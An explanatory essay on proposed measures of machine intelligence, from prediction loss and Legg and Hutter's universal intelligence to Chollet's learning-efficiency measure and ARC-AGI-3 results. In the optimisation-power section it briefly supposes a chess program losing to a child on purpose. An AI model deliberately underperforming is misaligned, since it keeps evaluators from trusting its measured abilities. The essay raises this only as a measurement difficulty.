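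A text predictor can still be better than the people who wrote the text. Predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. The writer only has to multiply, but predicting the primes requires factoring the product, which is much harder. The model can also learn from many experts at once, and it will predict stronger moves if it is told that a grandmaster played a chess game. The loss combines all of this with knowledge of typical blunders, spelling mistakes and favourite phrases, and we can't tell from a single total how much each contributed.

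The forum post goes further and argues that models trained this way will never lead to superintelligence. That doesn't follow from the chess example, because after a model has learned to predict text, developers can also train it with rewards, for instance for winning games or for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. As this training moves the chess model's probability from the blunder to the winning move, the model plays better, and its loss on human games rises from 0.61 towards 3.2.

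For a similar reason, Huang and colleagues studied only base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions. After that further training, a model no longer predicts arbitrary text, so its bits per character aren't comparable with those of a base model. They thought this restriction mattered little, because many people believed at the time that models gain nearly all their intelligence before the further training. That belief has become harder to defend. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes newer models that developers train by trial and error, and reports that language models have recently solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

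### A test of flawless prediction

With SuperARC, a test published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tried to keep the advantages of compression while avoiding the habits of human authors. In his interview with Nautilus, Zenil defines superintelligence as a system that flawlessly picks out the key features of data and uses them to predict whatever can be predicted. Nobody can predict random data, so the test uses a mathematical theory of randomness to determine what an ideal system could predict.

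The tasks cover abstraction (finding a compact model of some data), inverse problems (working back from a result to what produced it), and the prediction and generation of short sequences. Zenil chose them because he sees science as compression. Astronomers, for example, collected long lists of planetary positions and then found short rules that reproduced them. He contrasts these tasks with tests such as ARC, which uses picture puzzles and, in his view, requires a machine to behave like a person.

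Some newer language models did worse on SuperARC than older ones. Zenil takes this as evidence that developers are optimising their models for tests based on human abilities, which makes the models seem intelligent without making them so at a deeper level. But he also says that supporters of deep learning, who expect general intelligence to come from more data and pattern matching, are more right than he used to believe.

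The decline could also be consistent with progress, because models can get worse at continuing abstract sequences while getting better at other work, just as the chess model gets worse at predicting amateurs while it learns to win. According to Nautilus, an amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and leading mathematicians checked the central idea. Zenil replies that such systems are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to programs that follow formal rules of logic. This distinction matters for a theory of how language models work, but less for judging what the whole system can do.

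Short sequences also make it hard to say which answer is right. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, the computer chosen for measuring program length. Changing the machine can lengthen or shorten every program by up to a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for a million digits, but for twelve digits it can change which continuation has the shortest program. A model that gives a different answer from the examiner's may just have used a different notion of simplicity.

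The definition also requires flawless abstraction, which no computer can achieve because none can find the shortest description of every set of data. Even a machine that outperformed every person at every task would not qualify. The definition can serve as an ideal for comparing systems, but not as a test of whether a system is superintelligent in the ordinary sense of being far more intelligent than people.

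### Counting outputs instead of errors

Another proposal keeps the idea that intelligence means doing a lot with a short description, but leaves out prediction error altogether. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where C(S) is the length of the system's full description in bits, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly.

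The formula separates memorising from what Choi calls knowing. A table of all products of single-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A larger table contains more answers but needs far more space, so its density is lower. Long multiplication needs only the small table and rules for carrying, about 800 bits in total, and can multiply numbers of any length. Its density for n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.08 for ten digits and 8 for a thousand. In Choi's sense, a system knows a subject if its description stays the same size while the number of independent outputs grows without limit.

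This is a useful test for memorisation, which a low error rate on familiar questions can't rule out, but it gives strange results as a ranking of intelligence. In multiplication, the 800-bit method has over a hundred billion times the density of a human brain, whose size Choi puts at about 10¹⁴ bits. Choi considers this a consequence of the brain's breadth, and relies mainly on whether density keeps growing as the problems get larger. But by that criterion an addition program, a chess engine, a language model and a person all count as knowing their subjects, so it doesn't rank them.

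The definition also leaves out correctness, which Choi argues is a separate question that depends on the subject. On this view, a system that produces endless wrong answers from a short rule is badly calibrated, not unintelligent. But the definition then seems to admit a program that repeats whatever the user types, since its description is shorter than the multiplication method's and its outputs are independent whenever its inputs are. Choi admits that a source of truly random numbers technically passes, and uses correctness to decide whether a system's outputs are directed at a subject, which again requires someone to supply the right answers.

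### What a perfect predictor can lack

Prediction error is most useful for comparing base models on text that resembles the work people want them to do. It is much less useful for comparing systems that make decisions, because it depends only on what happened, while whether a decision was good also depends on what would have happened if the system had chosen differently.

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to every patient with a severe infection and to nobody else. Of the severe patients, 40% die, and of the others, 10%. If the records contain no other useful information, a model that predicts these two rates has the lowest possible log loss on them. A doctor considering withdrawing the drug needs to know how many severe patients would die without it. The model's loss would be the same whether it predicted 20% or 90%, because the records contain no severe patients who didn't get the drug. Finding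 out would require an experiment or reasoning from knowledge of how the drug works.

Even a system that could answer every such question would still have to choose what to do. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can predict exactly how the board will look after any sequence of moves, and a grandmaster can do no better. The grandmaster wins because she finds good moves among an enormous number of possible ones. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor by considering the possible sequences of actions and choosing the one with the highest expected reward.

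## Can intelligence be scored as success averaged over all possible tasks?

Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, is an agent's expected reward summed over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more. It measures what an agent achieves, so an agent that predicts well but acts badly gets a low score. The sum includes all tasks, so nobody has to list them. However, the weights depend on the choice of computer for measuring simplicity, and most criticism of the measure concerns that choice.

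### From the definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then make each part of that definition precise.

The agent, π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An agent can be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. The environment, μ, takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. In the game with two fair coins, for example, the environment rewards a guess of "1 head" with probability 1/2 and guesses of "0" and "2" with probability 1/4 each.

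Rewards define the agent's goal in each environment. A tester can't explain a goal in words to every possible agent, just as a trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, but both can reward the right behaviour. The agent always tries to collect reward, which the environment can give for anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

An agent that plays forever might collect an infinite amount of reward, which would make scores impossible to compare. Researchers often deal with this by discounting, which means multiplying a reward that is i rounds away by γ^i, where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds from now counts as 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. But any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter instead allow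 only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The agent's value in an environment is then its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

One of their examples is a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 1/2^(k+4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round, and sliding down in round k gives a reward of 1/2^k. An agent that considers only the next reward always rests and earns 1/16 in total, while one that climbs whenever possible earns 1/3.

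The "wide range of environments" is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can calculate that a coin has a one-half probability of landing heads even though it can't predict the toss. Legg and Hutter exclude all other environments because nobody could use them in a computer test, and most would have no structure for an agent to learn. They argue that the set probably includes the real world, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

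These environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and any equal weight above zero would give an infinite total. Legg and Hutter set the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is preferable. Intelligence tests already reward this preference for simplicity. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5.

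Putting these parts together gives the measure:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of agent π.
- E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on the reference machine.
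- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment.

No program on the reference machine is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and the score is always between 0 and 1.

A complex environment can be easy. If it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, doing nothing works as well as anything else. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want agents to benefit, on average, from preferring simple explanations, even though this preference will sometimes lead to failure. Suppose a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note, except that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent player who doesn't know this will have learned by then to say yes every time.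 A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. But describing this game takes a longer program than describing one in which "yes" always wins, so that player's survival adds little to the score.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because it can only play chess and chess has a small weight. Legg and Hutter expect it to score below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They don't know how well a person would do, but they suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

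### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI starts by giving each computable environment the weight it has in the formula. After each observation, it uses Bayes' theorem to raise the weights of the environments that made the observation likely and lower the others. It then considers every possible course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward.

For example, suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open only one door. A 3-bit program describes the environment with the prize on the left, and a 5-bit program describes the one with the prize on the right. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns the left door four times the probability of the right, and opening it has an expected reward of 0.8. If the agent can first look through a window, which reduces the prize to 0.9, it is certain to win that amount, so AIXI looks first. It doesn't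 need a separate rule for exploring, because its calculation of expected reward already includes the benefit of knowing more.

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence because it plans with the same weights that determine its score, but this doesn't make it the best agent at every task. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. As the set becomes broader, AIXI must eventually win, provided both have learned from the same data.

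Universal intelligence therefore has a best possible score, which most tests of intelligence lack. But no computer can run AIXI, the agent that would achieve it. AIXI also can't model a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because it models only computable environments and AIXI is not computable.

### Two reference machines, two rankings

A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. To see how much this matters, suppose only three environments count, and two agents, P and Q, earn the following rewards in them. Real programs would be much longer than the ones here.

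| Environment | P's reward | Q's reward | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Market | 0.2 | 0.7 | 5 bits | 3 bits |

On machine 1, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32:

- P scores 0.8/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.23
- Q scores 0.3/4 + 0.7/8 + 0.7/32 = 0.18

On machine 2, they are 1/32, 1/4 and 1/8:

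- P scores 0.8/32 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.10
- Q scores 0.3/32 + 0.7/4 + 0.7/8 = 0.27

P is more intelligent on machine 1 and Q is more intelligent on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

Machines differ in this way because their designers decide what to build into them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example that a machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

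Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine made little difference to Kolmogorov complexity, since the lengths on two machines never differ by more than the length of a program that translates between them. But the formula uses the length as an exponent, so each extra bit halves a task's weight. None of the lengths in the table changes by more than three bits, yet the weight of the coin game falls to an eighth of its earlier value. If the translating program is 100 bits long, a weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

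### Agents that never find out they are wrong

Solomonoff's predictor can recover from a bad choice of machine because it observes what happens next even when its prediction was wrong. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes that an action would be disastrous, it may never take that action and so never discover the mistake.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this to construct reference machines on which AIXI behaves very badly. They start with any rule that a computer can follow, such as "always press the left button". They put a large weight on an environment that works normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. They call the resulting set of weights a dogmatic prior.

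Suppose the threatening environment starts with ten times the weight of all the ordinary ones together. AIXI then assigns a 91% probability to losing all future reward if it breaks the rule. Even if the ordinary environments gave the maximum reward of 1 for breaking it, the expected reward would be only 0.09, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. Nothing it observes while obeying can change the 91% figure, because the threatening environment looks exactly like the ordinary ones until the agent breaks the rule.

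A dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep following a very bad rule, as long as the rule yields enough reward. For example, if AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a sequence of zeros and ones, such a prior can make it follow a rule that gets only every third digit right, even though random guessing would get half of them right.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of rounds. This prior mixes every possible way of swapping the agent's actions, so every action has the same expected reward for AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, from acting at all.

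Under these priors, an AIXI built for one machine can have a universal intelligence score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. An examiner can also make AIXI fail by choosing how to weight the environments. Suppose 99.9% of the weight is on an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

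Comparing agents in each environment, without weights, doesn't rank them if every computable environment counts. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every such environment and better in some. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one of them forever for its choice and never rewards the other.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were real. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, whose average shortfall from the best possible reward goes to zero on any machine. But this agent has to try actions that it believes are probably very harmful or dangerous. The standard of success is also weak, because an agent can meet it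 by entering a trap where every action is equally bad. Exploration may produce a better agent, but the examiner still has to choose a machine to score it.

### Hibbard's no-free-lunch argument

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) had already shown that the measure is biased unless the choice of reference machine is limited. It also adapted the measure to environments with a finite number of states and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version. A journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011), presents the same two results.

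Averaging success over all possible tasks can give every agent the same score. Suppose an agent goes left or right once, and each direction gives a reward of either 0 or 1. There are four possible environments: both directions give 1, neither does, only left does, or only right does. An agent that goes left gets 1 in two of the four, and so does an agent that goes right. If the environments have equal weight, every agent averages one half.

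When critics cite no-free-lunch theorems, Legg and Hutter reply that their measure doesn't weight environments equally. But the weights then determine which agent scores higher. If the environment that rewards only going left has the shorter program, the agent that goes left counts as more intelligent, and a designer can reverse that ranking by swapping the two environments' programs. Hibbard took his result as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

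### Are simpler worlds more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject weighting environments by simplicity, whichever machine is used to measure it. They approve of Legg and Hutter's attempt to connect intelligence with making good decisions in many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. Scientists find simple and complex things side by side. Elementary particles form molecules and galaxies, and individual people form families and nations. Dominitz and Manski also object that "simplicity" is vague, and that people interpret it very differently and superintelligent machines might too.

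Machine learning researchers have reasons to prefer simple models, such as lower computing requirements or greater reliability on new data. Dominitz and Manski point out that these reasons don't require the world to be simple.

Legg and Hutter can answer part of this. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a machine, so the vagueness is limited to that choice. Some preference for simplicity is also unavoidable. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so if the weights have a finite total, all environments beyond some length must together have very little weight. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with every extra bit, and it would even allow someone to give environments of 1,000 bits more weight than environments of 10 bits.

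A defender could also treat the weights as part of the definition of "intelligence" rather than as a claim about the real world. An examiner who expects 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8 is testing for a preference that most people consider intelligent. This avoids the objection, but someone who defines intelligence differently can then choose different weights without being wrong.

### Looking for a natural machine

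The machines in these counterexamples are strange, so an obvious reply is to use a natural machine instead. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural. For instance, the indifference prior requires a machine whose shortest program has more bits than the agent has rounds to play, and the construction fails if the agent plays longer.

But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller looked for a stable set of probabilities over all machines, based on how easily they can imitate one another, and found that none exists. Another idea is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

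Requiring short translators wouldn't necessarily exclude dogmatic machines either. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the example machine with a threshold of 0.1 can run an ordinary machine's programs with at most four extra bits. A translator in the other direction must include the rule that AIXI has to obey, but "do nothing" is a very short rule.

Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. AIXI could then learn which environments the machine gives more weight, and according to Legg and Veness it would score highly on any machine. They accept that the choice of machine still matters for weaker agents, which include every agent that anyone can build.

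### Estimating the score by sampling

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, whichever machine they use. Someone who finds a 50-bit program for an environment knows that the environment's complexity is at most 50 bits. To show that it is exactly 50, they would have to rule out every shorter program, including any that are still running after a billion steps.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the measure's main limitations and suggests replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that also accounts for running time. Even computable versions can take a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that an earlier test of this kind had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

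Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition and not a practical test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is a sequence with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, but statisticians can check for many and call a sequence random if they find none.

Legg and Veness turned the definition into a test that avoids calculating complexity. They generate environment programs at random, one bit at a time, as in Solomonoff induction. Shorter programs appear more often, so a plain average over the sampled environments has approximately the right weights. They call this average the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

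Legg and Veness used an adapted version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and they discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They ran each environment twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They used 10,000 samples for most agents.

After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected. From lowest to highest, they were:

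1. An agent that acts at random.
2. An agent that tracks the average reward for each action but ignores what it observes.
3. Three versions of Q-learning, a method that learns how much each action is worth in each situation, with the more sophisticated versions scoring higher.
4. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI.

MC-AIXI did comparatively worse in shorter runs, apparently because its more complicated model of the world took longer to learn. Its score rose consistently when it had more time to plan. A longer history to learn from seemed to stop helping after a certain point, but the measurements were too uncertain to be sure.

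The rankings stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or reversed the order in which it produced observations and rewards. This is some evidence that ordinary agents on an ordinary machine avoid the extreme results in Leike and Hutter's proofs. But these were small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness say other machines need testing. The agents were also easy to rank in advance. It is much harder to know whether the test would correctly rank two agents with very different strengths, such as P and Q.

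### Restricting the test to tasks people care about

A high score on such a test may be weak evidence that a program can do work that matters to people. Legg and Veness mention an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and Legg and Veness suspect that algorithms are better suited to such patterns than people are. If that is right, a program could score far higher than people on some formal tests and still be unable to run a shop.

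The exact measure has a similar problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. If the shortest program for a realistic job is 1,000 bits long, the job's weight is less than 10^(−300), so even perfect performance would add almost nothing to the score. A system far better than people at such jobs would score noticeably higher only if it also did better in much simpler environments.

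Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". Removing all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. An examiner could instead keep every task and choose a reference machine that gives more weight to the tasks that interest people. Legg and Veness suggest a machine that resembles the real world, so that each problem is about as likely in the test as in life, although they say it would be far more difficult to develop.

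Limiting the average to tasks that interest people, weighted by how often each one comes up, is probably the best way to make the measure useful. But it gives up the main advantage of averaging over everything, because somebody has to choose the tasks and their weights, and a surgeon's list will differ from a farmer's. Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum that extends far beyond people, rather than as a literal measurement, and they accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

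### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky has proposed a measure that doesn't require a set of environments. Optimisation power starts with the possible outcomes of a single situation, ranked by how much the agent wants them. It then counts, in bits, how small a share of them is at least as good as the one the agent achieved:

Optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes)

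Suppose an agent arranges ten coins and wants as many heads as possible. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements.

| Result | Arrangements at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 heads | 1 | 10 bits |
| 9 heads | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 8 heads | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 5 heads | 638 | 0.7 bits |

Each extra bit means the agent has hit a target half as large. The measure uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so nobody has to decide how much better ten heads is than nine.

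The score depends on how one counts the outcomes. If only the number of heads matters, there are 11 possible outcomes, from 0 to 10, and getting all heads scores 3.5 bits instead of 10. One could also weight each outcome by its probability without the agent. For fair coins, this gives 10 bits again. But if each coin would land heads 90% of the time anyway, all ten would do so 35% of the time, and getting all heads scores only 1.5 bits.

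The examiner also has to know what the agent wants. If the agent was trying to get tails, ten heads is the worst possible outcome and its optimisation power is zero. The same difficulty arises with a chess program that may be losing to a child on purpose.

More bits don't necessarily mean more intelligence. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so solving it is worth about 65 bits. Turning a thousand coins heads up is worth 1,000 bits, though a simple machine could do it. To measure general intelligence this way, an examiner would have to test the agent on many different goals and decide how much each counts.

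## Should a measure count what a system can do, or how efficiently it learns?

A machine that turns a thousand coins heads up needs no intelligence of its own, because the engineer who built it worked out how to do it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, believes the same is true of many programs that outperform people. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Universal intelligence, by contrast, counts a reward equally whether the agent learned how to earn it or its programmer built that knowledge in.

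### Buying skill

Chollet's simplest example is a program that is little more than a huge table listing a good action for each of many situations. In a new situation, the program takes the action listed for the most similar one. With enough entries, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would fail in any situation unlike those in the table.

OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

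If a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is intelligent, because she must have learned it with abilities that she can also use for other things. We can't infer this about Deep Blue, because its engineers wrote their knowledge of chess into it. In Chollet's view, the intelligence was in the engineers' work, and a program that records the result of that work is not itself intelligent.

### Chollet's formula

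For each task, Chollet multiplies the skill a system reaches by how hard it was to generalise from the training, and divides by what the system was given:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

He averages this over the possible courses of training and then over all the tasks the examiner cares about. "Value" is the importance the examiner gives to the task. The last three terms are all fractions of the same thing, the shortest program that solves the task:

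- Prior knowledge is the fraction that the system already contains before training. If the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and someone who could copy from the system would need only 800 more bits to write it, prior knowledge is 0.2.
- Experience is the relevant new information that training offers. Repeating something the system has already learned adds nothing, but repeating something it failed to learn counts again, so a slow learner needs more experience to reach the same skill.
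- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

The simplest program that fits the training examples may not be enough. Suppose the examples are −0.75, labelled "no", and 0.15, labelled "yes". The rule "yes if the number is above zero" fits both, but it fails if the test input is −0.1 and the right answer is "yes". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15.

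Here is how three systems might score on one task, with value and skill both set to 1:

| | Quick learner | Slow learner | System that starts with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Score | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |

The last system does the task perfectly and scores nothing. Chollet intends this, since he thinks intelligence must involve learning.

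An examiner can measure skill by testing the system, and can choose the tasks and their values. Nobody can compute the other three terms, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Upper limits on program length don't help much, since prior knowledge depends on the ratio of two lengths, which can't be bounded by upper limits alone. Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be "generally impractical". He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, on the same tasks, and counting how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill.

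A measure that compares a machine's learning time with a person's is hard to apply to superintelligence. If a machine can prove theorems that no person could prove after a lifetime of study, there is no human learning time to compare with the machine's. The comparison can cover only theorems that people can learn to prove, which leaves out the ability in which the machine most exceeds them.

Chollet wants a definition of intelligence that helps researchers build more flexible systems, and he doesn't claim that his is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

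### Puzzles that people can solve without training

Chollet put his recommendations into practice in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, where the second grid in each pair is a changed version of the first. The test-taker must work out the rule behind the changes and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. In another, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker draws the whole answer, including its size, and gets credit only if every square is right.

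People don't need training because the puzzles rely on what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of assumptions that people seem to be born with. For example, people assume that objects hold together and continue to exist, and that some objects pursue goals. Core Knowledge also includes small numbers and simple geometry, such as the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles contain no words or learned symbols. Since every puzzle follows a different rule, memorising old ones should help little.

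Developers still found ways to raise scores without making systems learn more efficiently. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a newer method in which a language model can invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions. The foundation believes that leading models had such training, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the test's colour codes, although the model's instructions mentioned neither the codes nor the test. This suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, though it doesn't show how much they raised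 its score.

### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody completed each one, not that a typical person can complete them all.

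An AI's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with the median for people who completed that level on their first try:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as people to finish a level scores 25% on it, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels and people need 20 actions for each. If an AI takes 20 actions on each of the first two levels, 40 on each of the next two, and never finishes the last, it earns 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75 points out of 15, or 32%.

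An AI can score up to 115% on a single level, but at most 100% on a whole game. An AI that matches people on every level therefore gets the same score as one that needs half as many actions. The test can show that a system has reached human performance, but not how far it exceeds it.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. The number of actions is a rough substitute for Chollet's "experience", since one action may reveal a game's main rule and another may reveal nothing. The score doesn't include prior knowledge, which the foundation instead tries to control by inventing games that require only Core Knowledge and are unlike existing ones.

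### Scores from March to September 2026

These results are from games that the foundation keeps private but uses to test commercial models. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model retains between moves.

| Reported | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Standard | 0.5% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | Standard | 0.4% |
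| March | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Standard | 0.2% |
| March | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Standard | 0.1% |
| July | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Standard | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize published both Astra results on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model can keep notes from one move to the next but loses the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

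OpenAI had complained in July that this loss of memory made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game again after every move (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). On the easier public games, the model scored 13.3% with the foundation's harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI estimated from records of the human tests that the average tester would have scored 48%.

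For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW's own coverage had repeated. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

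### Whose efficiency does the score measure?

Both of Astra's scores measure a model together with a harness. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter is a better guide to what a customer's system can do, since OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in its own products. It also allows a fairer comparison with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

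A harness can also contain its designer's solution to the problem. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. Chollet warned about this kind of skill, which comes from the designer's knowledge rather than the system's own learning. General-purpose memory is different because its designer puts no information about the games into it.

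In the adapter, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. If efficiency means learning a new game in few actions, Astra was more efficient than the typical person who completed these levels.

The run that scored 99.9% was much less efficient by other standards. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 for each one they completed. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model can save moves by using more computing power. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions computation, time, energy and risk as things a measure of efficiency could also include, and the ranking of people and machines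 may depend on which ones the examiner counts.

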